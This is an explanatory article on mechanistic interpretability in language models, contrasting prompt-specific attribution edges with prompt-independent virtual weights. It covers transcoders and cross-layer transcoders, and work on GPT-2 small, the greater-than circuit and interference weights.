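# Prompt-specific attributions and prompt-independent virtual weights between features in language models

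## How one feature affects another, on one prompt and in general

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. For language models, researchers now mostly describe this computation in terms of features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames or the state of Texas. A circuit is a set of features, with the connections between them, that accounts for some piece of the model's behaviour. To describe a circuit, researchers need to know how strongly each feature affects the others.

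Researchers can measure how one feature affects another in two ways. They can run the model on one prompt and measure how much an active feature added to another feature's input. This is a prompt-specific attribution, also called an edge because researchers usually draw it as a line in a graph. They can also multiply two sets of trained weights to get a virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt. In the simplest case, the edge is the virtual weight times the first feature's activation. This follows from how a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, adds up its intermediate results.

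### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. At each token position it carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

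Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads, and each head does this in two separable steps. It first uses the vectors at the current and earlier positions to compute an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. This pattern depends nonlinearly on the text. The head then transforms what it takes using its output-value (OV) matrix, which is the same for every text, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

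A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works within a single position. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back to the stream.

Because the residual stream is a sum, every later layer can read what an earlier layer writes. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one and called the products virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between the layers, although the architecture contains none. They also pointed out that the stream is crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions, and about as many will read from it later.

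### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Neurons make poor units for a circuit because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept spreads over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. These features are often easy to interpret, but the connections between them are hard to measure. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the effect changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature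 for Polish surnames that matters for some later feature on one input. We can't tell from that measurement whether English surnames would have worked just as well, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active on some inputs where the later feature is not.

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders instead, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer rather than a vector. From the MLP layer's input $x$ it predicts the MLP layer's output, by way of a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active:

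$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The hidden units are the features, and the numbers in $a$ are their activations. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), the direction it writes. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real output, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 768 dimensions, that is 24,576 features per layer. The features were about as easy to interpret as those of a sparse autoencoder. In a blind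 comparison on another small model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

It is less clear how much transcoder features differ from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. It also describes a prompt where the model predicts "red" and a few transcoder features do seem to combine several polysemantic neurons into one cleaner concept. Connections are calculated the same way whether a feature is essentially one neuron or a combination of several, but the difference affects how much meaning a reader should expect a "feature" to have.

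*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the separate transcoder for each layer with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later layer. The reconstruction of each layer's MLP output is the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier layers write to it. The intuition, according to *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, is that a concept can persist across many layers while its representation changes.

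Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce shorter circuits. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce one another through successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does the same, the CLT's circuit omits these interactions and is simpler than the real one.

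Substituting features for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and in the largest about 88 features were active on an average token. They ran the replacement model on prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token about half the time. That is a good result for such a drastic substitution, but the models differ often enough that anything learned from the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original.

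### Why an edge factorizes

Take a target feature $t$ in some layer, with encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$. Its input, before the nonlinearity, is

$$h_t = e_t \cdot x + b_t$$

where $x$ is the residual stream that the MLP layer reads. Since $x$ is a sum, the dot product splits into a sum as well, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention layer so far and one for each earlier MLP layer. Now put transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers. A transcoder's output is itself a sum of decoder vectors, each scaled by the activation of its feature, so the MLP terms split again, into one term per feature. A source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$ contributes

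$$e_t \cdot (a_s\, d_s) = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product is constant after training and is called the virtual weight, $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$. Dunefsky and colleagues call these two factors input-dependent and input-invariant. They cannot be separated this way with a sparse autoencoder on each side of an MLP layer, because the factor that multiplies the source's activation then runs through the MLP's nonlinearity and changes with the input.

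Collecting all the terms gives

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s V_{st} \;+\; e_t \cdot (\text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs} + \text{transcoder errors}) \;+\; \text{constants}$$

The sum gives the target feature's input, $h_t$. If $h_t$ is positive, ReLU passes it through unchanged, so the feature's activation equals its input. If $h_t$ is negative, the contributions still add up to it, but the activation is zero and the feature writes nothing to the residual stream. The transcoder errors are the part of each MLP layer's output that its transcoder does not reproduce, and they can be large.

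The derivation only requires that layers add their outputs to a common vector, so it applies beyond text models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) repeats it for a model that processes images.

For a CLT the source has several decoder vectors, and those that count are the ones whose output reaches the stream before the target reads it. If the source reads at layer $\ell_s$, the target reads at layer $\ell_t$, and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, then

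$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \,\le\, \ell \,<\, \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Suppose the source feature is at layer 3 and the target feature is at layer 6. The target reads the residual stream before the layer 6 MLP output is added, so it receives only what the source writes at layers 3, 4 and 5. If the source's decoder vectors for those layers have dot products of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 with the target's encoder vector, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.8. The source's write at layer 5 partly cancels its writes at layers 3 and 4, but the virtual weight gives only the net effect.

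### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is the network of all edges on one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. The plain replacement model is too inaccurate to base the graph on, since its errors compound from layer to layer. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the denominators of its normalization steps (which rescale the stream before it enters a layer), and the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and position. The local replacement model treats the saved patterns and denominators as constants and adds the differences back in, so its activations and outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function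 at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

Freezing the patterns and denominators makes the model linear between features. The only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions of the features themselves, so each feature's input is an exact weighted sum of what comes before it. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input changes for each unit of the source's activation, along all direct routes: the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes that pass through another feature do not count towards $w$. They appear in the graph as chains of several edges. The edges into a target add up to its input, $h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$, apart from any constant bias. The formula as printed in *Circuit Tracing* has the weights $w$ under the summation sign. The sentence around it describes a sum of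 edges, however, and only the edges, with their activations included, add up to the input.

Papers use the term "virtual weight" inconsistently. Ameisen and colleagues apply it to both $w$ and $V$, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it as the local derivative, which is $w$. The weight $w$ includes the attention patterns of one prompt, so it varies between prompts. $V$ is the same for every prompt because it covers only the route that stays within one position of the residual stream.

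*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source implementation of the procedure. The program runs the model on the prompt and uses the ten most likely next tokens as output nodes, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. The other nodes are the token embeddings, every feature that is active at some position, and the error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. For each output and each active feature, the program then makes one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network. It blocks the derivatives at the MLP outputs and treats attention patterns and denominators as constants, so a single pass yields every edge into that node. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt.

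Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read without pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that those into each node sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then $N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$ gives the total strength of all paths, of any length, between any two nodes. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

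A pruned graph can be quite easy to read. For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have positive edges to features that promote the right initial letter in the right place, and those have positive edges to a feature that promotes the output "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one of the words in the original model, the corresponding initial-letter features weakened, as expected from the graph.

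Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes are one reason, because the graph doesn't show where their contribution comes from. Researchers track this problem with a replacement score, the fraction of influence from input tokens to output that passes only through features. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) let the number of active features vary between layers, with the total per token unchanged, and raised the score by 0.04.

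To check the edges, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the effect on later features. The influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that graphs identify the right features, but weaker evidence for any single edge, because influence sums over all paths between two features.

### What changes from one prompt to the next

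The most obvious thing that varies is the source's activation. A source that is off has no outgoing edges, however large its weights.

The target's state also matters, because a graph normally includes a feature only where it is active, and so omits important cases where one feature suppresses another completely. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, this suppression keeps the "can't answer" features off, so they and the negative edges into them are missing from the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

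Normalization contributes another varying factor. Before a layer reads the residual stream, most transformers divide it by a measure of the vector's overall size at that position. The other parts of normalization are fixed linear operations, and as Elhage and colleagues note, one can fold them into the neighbouring weights. The division remains. If $\sigma_t$ is the denominator at the target's layer and position, the residual-direct contribution, the part that stays at one position, is

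$$\frac{a_s V_{st}}{\sigma_t}$$

The normalization denominator differs across prompts and positions, but at one position on one prompt it is the same for every source. Doubling it halves every residual-direct edge into the target without changing their order or ratios, so it can be ignored when ranking the sources of one active target. It does matter when comparing edges into different targets, or edges into one target on two prompts, and it can determine whether the target is active at all. Treating it as fixed is also an approximation, because a strong source makes the whole vector longer and so shrinks every source's contribution, including its own. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this approximation is why the local replacement model often gets the size of an intervention's effect badly wrong even when it gets the direction roughly right. At least a very small model can do without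 normalization. The one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has none, so the problem doesn't arise there.

Attention patterns complicate matters most. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains when an edge involves attention. Transcoder features read and write within one position, so if the source and target are at different positions, the whole edge runs through attention heads. If they are at the same position, part of the edge runs directly through the residual stream, and part can still pass through heads that attend to that position.

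Attention-mediated paths have fixed weights of their own. Let $M_h$ be the OV matrix of head $h$, and let $\alpha_h$ be the attention weight from the target's position back to the source's. Leaving normalization aside, the source contributes

$$a_s\,\alpha_h\,\big(e_t \cdot M_h\, d_s\big)$$

along this path. For a CLT feature, $d_s$ stands for the sum of everything the source has written before the head reads. The expression in brackets is a virtual weight like any other: decoder vector, OV matrix, encoder vector, all fixed after training. But two prompt-dependent numbers scale it instead of one. Take a path with a fixed weight of 2.0 and a source with an activation of 3. If the head puts half its attention on the source's position, the path contributes 3.0. If it puts a hundredth there, the path contributes 0.06, from the same source at the same strength.

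A path can also go through several heads in turn. The fixed part then contains the product of their OV matrices, and the varying part contains the product of their attention weights. The full edge is the sum over all such paths plus the residual-direct term, if there is one. With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at every attention layer (one of the heads, or staying in the residual stream), which gives 371,293 combinations across five layers, before counting the positions a path might visit. A backward pass computes the total without listing the paths, which is why graphs are feasible. But a table of every attention-mediated virtual weight is infeasible for all but shallow models, and researchers who speak of global weights usually mean the residual-direct ones. This leaves out a lot, since *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) needed more than forty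 heads to account for most of a typical edge in a model with ordinary attention.

Freezing the attention patterns also means that attributions can't explain why the heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues return to a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. That edge is correct but explains very little, because it doesn't show how the model picked out that token among all the others. Virtual weights don't show this either, since both measures leave out the computation of the attention pattern.

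### Large weights that never appear in a graph

Two sources and one target are enough to show how the two measures differ. Source P has a virtual weight of 0.8 to the target, and source Q has one of 1.6. All three features are at the same position, attention contributes nothing, the denominator is 1, and the target becomes active when its input exceeds 1.5.

| Prompt | Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
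|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| First | Q | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Second | P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second | Q | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

On the first prompt the target's input is 4.0, all of it from P. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that P drives the target and would have no reason to suspect that Q exists, although Q has twice P's weight. On the second prompt Q supplies 1.6 of a total of 2.0. If the denominator on that prompt were 2 instead of 1, the edge from P would be 0.2 and the edge from Q would be 0.8. Q would still contribute four times as much as P, but the total of 1.0 would be below the threshold, so the target would be off and neither edge would appear in the graph.

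Virtual weights alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Q ranks first among the target's virtual weights, but if Q is hardly ever active when the target is, that ranking describes almost nothing the model does. With 24,576 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, there are about 40 billion pairs of features in different layers. Every pair has a virtual weight, though the model has only some 120 million parameters, and many of the pairs are never active on the same token. A large weight between two such features can be interference, a by-product of passing many connections through a narrow residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

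A researcher who wants to know which features produced the answer on a particular prompt therefore needs the edges. The virtual weight is more general. It is how much input the source feature would supply to the target, per unit of activation, on any prompt where the source is active. The researcher can't determine from the weights alone how often the source is active.

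## GPT-2 small: identifying features without reading the text

The split of an edge into a prompt-dependent activation and a fixed virtual weight goes back to Dunefsky and colleagues. *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, 2024), a forum post published on 30 April 2024, described the method, and the full paper followed in June. To see how much they could learn from the fixed part, the researchers picked features of GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any of the text that activates it.

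### The problem with sparse autoencoders

A common way to measure the effect of one sparse autoencoder feature on another is to take the derivative through the MLP layer between them. This derivative changes with the input, so the attribution holds only for the input used to compute it.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't really solve this. Suppose a feature $s$ before the layer raises the input of two neurons, one of which raises a feature $t$ after the layer by 2 while the other lowers it by 2. The attribution is +2 on inputs where only the first neuron is active and −2 where only the second is. If both kinds of input are equally common, the average is zero, and a researcher relying on it would conclude that $s$ doesn't affect $t$. Dunefsky and colleagues note more generally that an average loses what matters on a particular input.

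In the Polish-surname example, one prompt couldn't show whether English surnames would have worked just as well. Virtual weights help because a researcher can look up the weight from an English-surname feature to the same target, even though no English surname occurs in the prompt. If that weight is similar to the Polish-surname feature's, an equally active English-surname feature would have contributed about as much.

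The transcoder moves the variation between inputs into its feature activations, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes into the error. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders at once raised the average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, from 3.59 to 4.23. So the virtual weights are exactly the same for every input, but they are the weights of an approximation of the model.

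### De-embeddings

Virtual weights connect one feature to another. To find out what a feature responds to, one also needs a connection to words, and for this Dunefsky and colleagues use what they call a de-embedding. They multiply the embedding of every token in the vocabulary by the feature's encoder vector:

$$W_E^{\top} e_t$$

Here $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings. The result contains more than 50,000 numbers, one for the amount each token would add directly to the feature's input. A de-embedding is a set of virtual weights in which token embeddings take the place of decoder vectors.

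For one feature in layer 0, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers concluded that the feature responds to Polish surnames. That is a reasonable summary, but "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, so someone else might have called it a feature for surnames from a wider region.

De-embeddings work best in layer 0, because the token's representation has changed little by then. By layer 8, much of the information about a token reaches a feature through earlier MLP layers, which a de-embedding leaves out. For a deeper feature, the researchers therefore found the layer 0 features with the largest virtual weights to it, then read the de-embeddings of those features.

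### Feature 355

The puzzle had three rules. The researchers could not look at the tokens of any prompt, and referred to prompts and positions only by number. They could run the model on the prompts and use the resulting activations and edges. They could also use anything computed from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

One of the features they drew was number 355 in the layer 8 transcoder (the ninth of 12, since numbering starts at zero). They began with a list of the prompts on which it was most active and chose position 37 of prompt 5701, where its activation was 11.91. They then traced the feature's input backwards, keeping only the largest contributions at each step. This led to position 37 itself and, through attention heads, to positions 31, 35 and 36. Choosing the prompt and tracing the input both required activations, but the researchers used the weights to find out what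 the contributing features represent.

| Position | Contributing feature | What they looked up | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Layer 0, no. 10109 | Its de-embedding | ( |
| 35 | Layer 6, no. 21046 | Its two largest virtual weights from layer 0, and the de-embeddings of those two features | kowski, chenko, owicz; Burnett, Hawkins, Johnston |
| 36 | Layer 0, no. 13196 | Its de-embedding | 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 |
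| 37 | Layer 0, nos. 9188 and 16632 | Their de-embeddings | Variants of the semicolon |
| 37 | Layer 6, no. 11831 | Its largest virtual weights from layer 0 | The same two semicolon features |

The hidden text seemed to consist of an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations, such as the one in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". On a second prompt they found a similar pattern, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They then stopped guessing and read the text. The strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was the passage at prompt 5701, and another citation of the same form.

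The guess was right, though one detail in the reconstruction seems wrong. In "(Poeck, 1969;" a comma separates the name from the year, so position 35 should hold the comma, and the three unknown tokens should be pieces of the name. The layer 6 feature at position 35 presumably responds to information about the name that attention heads have moved there from the preceding tokens. If so, the two surname features in layer 0 were not active at position 35, even though they have the largest virtual weights to the layer 6 feature.

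A plot in the forum post fits this reading. For a layer 6 feature with the same two largest virtual weights, the largest contributions on one input came from three other layer 0 features. So the researchers could correctly infer from the weights what the feature represents, but would have been wrong about what activated it on that input. Dunefsky adds that in a brief experiment the virtual weights were a decent guide to which sources contribute most across many inputs, so the mismatch may matter less on average.

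### The other blind studies

Even under these rules, a researcher can reconstruct much of the hidden text by looking up the de-embeddings of the active layer 0 features, because those features mostly respond to single tokens. The researchers found the parenthesis, the year and the semicolon this way. For a stricter test, they ran "restricted" studies, in which they also barred themselves from using any information about layer 0 transcoder features on particular prompts.

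The paper's main text mentions nine blind studies in one place and eight in another. Nine is correct, since Dunefsky and colleagues list nine in the appendix to the later version. Two followed the ordinary rules and seven were restricted. Five of the nine ended in a correct hypothesis, two ended in a mostly correct one, and two failed.

Five successes out of nine is far better than guesswork, given how many things a feature could respond to, and the researchers chose the features at random rather than picking easy ones. But with so few features, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 21% and 86%, if the nine are a fair sample. All nine also come from one layer of one small model. The researchers checked feature 355 against its strongest examples, but a feature can respond to other things at lower activations.

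The studies don't test weights on their own either, because even under the restricted rules, the researchers could use activations to choose which later-layer features to look up. Someone with only the weights would have had to consider every earlier feature at once.

### Two-digit numbers in the greater-than circuit

A second test used a behaviour that *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had already explained. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a small part of the model, or circuit, that produces this behaviour. In this circuit, the last MLP layers raise the probability of years after the start year. They also found that some related tasks activate the same circuit.

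Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined the behaviour with transcoders. Their search on a single prompt gave high attributions to layer 10 features that received input from earlier features through attention head 1 in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and selected the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across them. The strongest edges into these features through that head came from layer 0 features whose top de-embedding tokens were two-digit numbers.

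Next they repeated the search without activations, looking for the layer 0 features with the largest fixed weights to the same layer 10 features through the same head. The top five tokens in these features' de-embeddings almost always included two-digit numbers.

The result for the edges is not very surprising, because the 100 prompts differ only in two digits and any variation in a feature's activation between them has to come from those digits. The weights aren't constrained in this way. They cover all the features in layer 0, most of which are inactive on these prompts, and any of them could have had a large weight by accident. Only 100 of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so five tokens drawn at random would include one about 1% of the time. The researchers found the agreement somewhat unexpected.

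Still, the researchers had already used prompts to identify the head and the layer 10 features, so they were using the weights to confirm a connection whose route and endpoint they knew. Ranking all the virtual weights in the model and finding the greater-than circuit near the top would have been much stronger evidence, but they did not do this. The study shows that large fixed weights can reflect real computation, though one circuit can't show how often they do.

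The researchers also used the weights to propose how the comparison works. For each of the three layer 10 features that varied most, they calculated how strongly each possible start year would activate the feature (the year's de-embedding score) and how much the feature directly raises or lowers the score of each possible end year. The start years with the highest de-embedding scores were those for which the feature raises the scores of later end years and lowers the scores of earlier ones. GPT-2 small may therefore approximate "greater than" with a few features, each active for a certain range of start years and promoting the years that follow.

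To see how few features are enough, they kept only the 1 to 65 features that varied most and set the layer 10 transcoder's other features to zero. They did the same with the neurons of the original layer. Below 24 features, the transcoder did better than an equal number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. That feature varies a lot between prompts, but it raises all end years about equally, so it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

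Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that they present only a few qualitative cases and that a more systematic analysis would strengthen the results. Their account of the greater-than circuit also does not explain why the head attends to the start year.

### A different meaning of "local" and "global"

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method for GPT-2 small, developed at about the same time. Dunefsky and colleagues list the factorization as one difference between the two papers, but Ge and colleagues describe the same constant, which they call edge invariance.

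"Local" and "global" in the title have different meanings from those in the transcoder paper, where Dunefsky and colleagues use "local" for what holds on one input and "global" for the model's behaviour in general. For Ge and colleagues, a local circuit explains why an intermediate feature is active, and a global circuit runs all the way to the model's output. They compute both on one input at a time, so even their global circuits are prompt-specific.

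Because the weights are constant, they largely expect a feature to become active again when its main source becomes active on another input, unless new sources with negative edges are active too. Their example of a feature for text inside square brackets shows how much this condition matters. On the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature in layer 0 supplies 104.1% of the target's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2", and 314.2% at "3", just after the inner bracket closes. The share can exceed 100% because other sources, chiefly a closing-bracket feature, subtract from the total. At "3", they cancel about two thirds of the opening bracket's contribution.

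Most of this influence passes through one attention head, whose attention to the opening bracket fades as the text goes on. The contribution therefore shrinks with distance from the bracket, although the weights stay the same.

A pair of sentences shows a more serious difficulty with generalising from one prompt. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and still does when the first two names are swapped. Earlier research on attention heads had treated the two as the same task, and Ge and colleagues found the same heads at work in both, but completely different features. The model uses a feature for the second of two joined names when "Mary" comes after "and", and one for people or things likely to be the main topic when "Mary" comes first. This is only one pair of prompts, but a researcher who had graphed either sentence would have had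 no reason to expect a different circuit for the other. Ge and colleagues concede that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

They went further than the transcoder paper on attention. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of positions, using two fixed matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$. Leaving normalization aside, a feature $s$ at the current position and a feature $u$ at an earlier one add

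$$a_s\,a_u\,\big(d_s^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_u\big)$$

to the score. The part in brackets is again the same for every input, but now it multiplies two activations instead of one. On a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, for example, one head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest terms pair a feature for "Web" with a feature for tokens that come right after "Web". The head then copies the "M" to help predict the next token.

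### Later uses of the factorization

Several later studies cite the factorization but mainly use its prompt-specific part. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied it to a model that identifies cell types from lists of active genes. Their main circuit comes from a single cell in the inner lining of an artery and includes features for three genes known to matter in such cells.

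Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked whether the Qwen-3 models settle on a word such as "accountant" before choosing "a" or "an". They drew a separate graph for each example in their dataset, then changed the relevant features to see whether the answer changed. Their evidence that the mechanism is general comes from repeating this across examples, and they did not use virtual weights as separate evidence.

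The factorization also needs an extra condition with some newer transcoders. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses transcoders that keep only a fixed number of features active, the ones with the largest inputs. The virtual weight then gives a source's effect on the target only if the target is among those selected, which also depends on the other features' inputs.

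*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) came closest to continuing the blind studies on a large scale. Its program, WeightLens, describes features automatically from weights. For each feature, it picks out the tokens and earlier features whose weights to that feature are far larger than the rest, and adds the tokens already found for those earlier features. It then runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only the ones that activate the feature. WeightLens found tokens that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, but only 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, two newer and larger models.

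De-embeddings in particular became less reliable. A layer 20 feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but its top de-embedding tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activate it. A researcher could still identify the feature through its unusually large virtual weight from a layer 18 feature, whose top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL".

The check on single tokens can also reject connections that may be real. A layer 3 feature responds to Python code that draws plots, and a layer 2 feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" has a large virtual weight to it. But those words alone don't activate the layer 3 feature, which may need the surrounding code too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't tell whether such a connection is meaningful without looking at activations on real text. Other large weights look like noise. For example, one of the strongest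 virtual weights to a layer 21 feature that responds to insects living on plants comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

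## An 18-layer model: large weights between unrelated features, and corrections from data

Ameisen and colleagues studied their 18-layer research model mostly by drawing graphs for single prompts, but they also hoped virtual weights would show how features interact in every context. Many of the largest weights joined features with no apparent connection, the same problem Golimblevskaia and colleagues met a few months later when they found an FAQ feature among the strongest inputs to an insect feature. Ameisen and colleagues attributed these weights to interference, and tried to correct for it by multiplying each weight by a statistic of how active the two features are on the same tokens.

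### The "Say a game name" feature

The researchers' example is a feature they labelled "Say a game name", meaning that it promotes the names of games as the next token. They calculated its virtual weights to other features and listed the largest, both positive and negative. The list included another "Say a game name" feature and a feature for Ultimate frisbee, which make sense, but many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

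Such a list doesn't prove interference. The transcoder may have learned poor features, in which case the connections between them wouldn't mean much either. The labels may also be misleading, because researchers name a feature after reading some of the text that activates it. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for everything a feature responds to. One feature that they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A connection that looks senseless might make sense given a complete description of both features.

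However, the activation data favour interference. For many of the game feature's large weights, the two connected features were rarely active on the same token, so the weights could rarely have any effect.

### Why unrelated features overlap

A virtual weight is zero only when the decoder and encoder vectors are orthogonal. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, so most pairs of features must overlap at least slightly.

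Suppose a model has to pass three separate signals through two dimensions, and spaces their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. Each signal reaches its own target with a weight of 1 and each of the other two targets with a weight of −0.5. The model's task doesn't require those six negative weights, which exist only because three directions don't fit into two dimensions without overlapping. When a model packs more features into its layers than they have dimensions, the weights between the features have to overlap too, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition.

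In a larger space each overlap is smaller, but there are many more pairs. If all the vectors in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream have length 1 and point in random directions, the typical overlap between two of them is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. If we compare one target's encoder vector with 10 million random decoder vectors, the largest overlap will usually be between 0.08 and 0.09, more than five times the typical value.

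This makes it hard to find real connections by looking for large weights. Suppose the target really depends on one source, whose overlap with it is 0.05. About 7,000 of the 10 million random vectors would have a larger overlap by chance, and a researcher who started from the largest would have to check all of them first. The problem is worse if the researcher ranks the whole model's weights at once. Ten million features spread over 17 layers form almost 50 trillion pairs in different layers, and among that many random pairs the largest overlap would be about 0.12.

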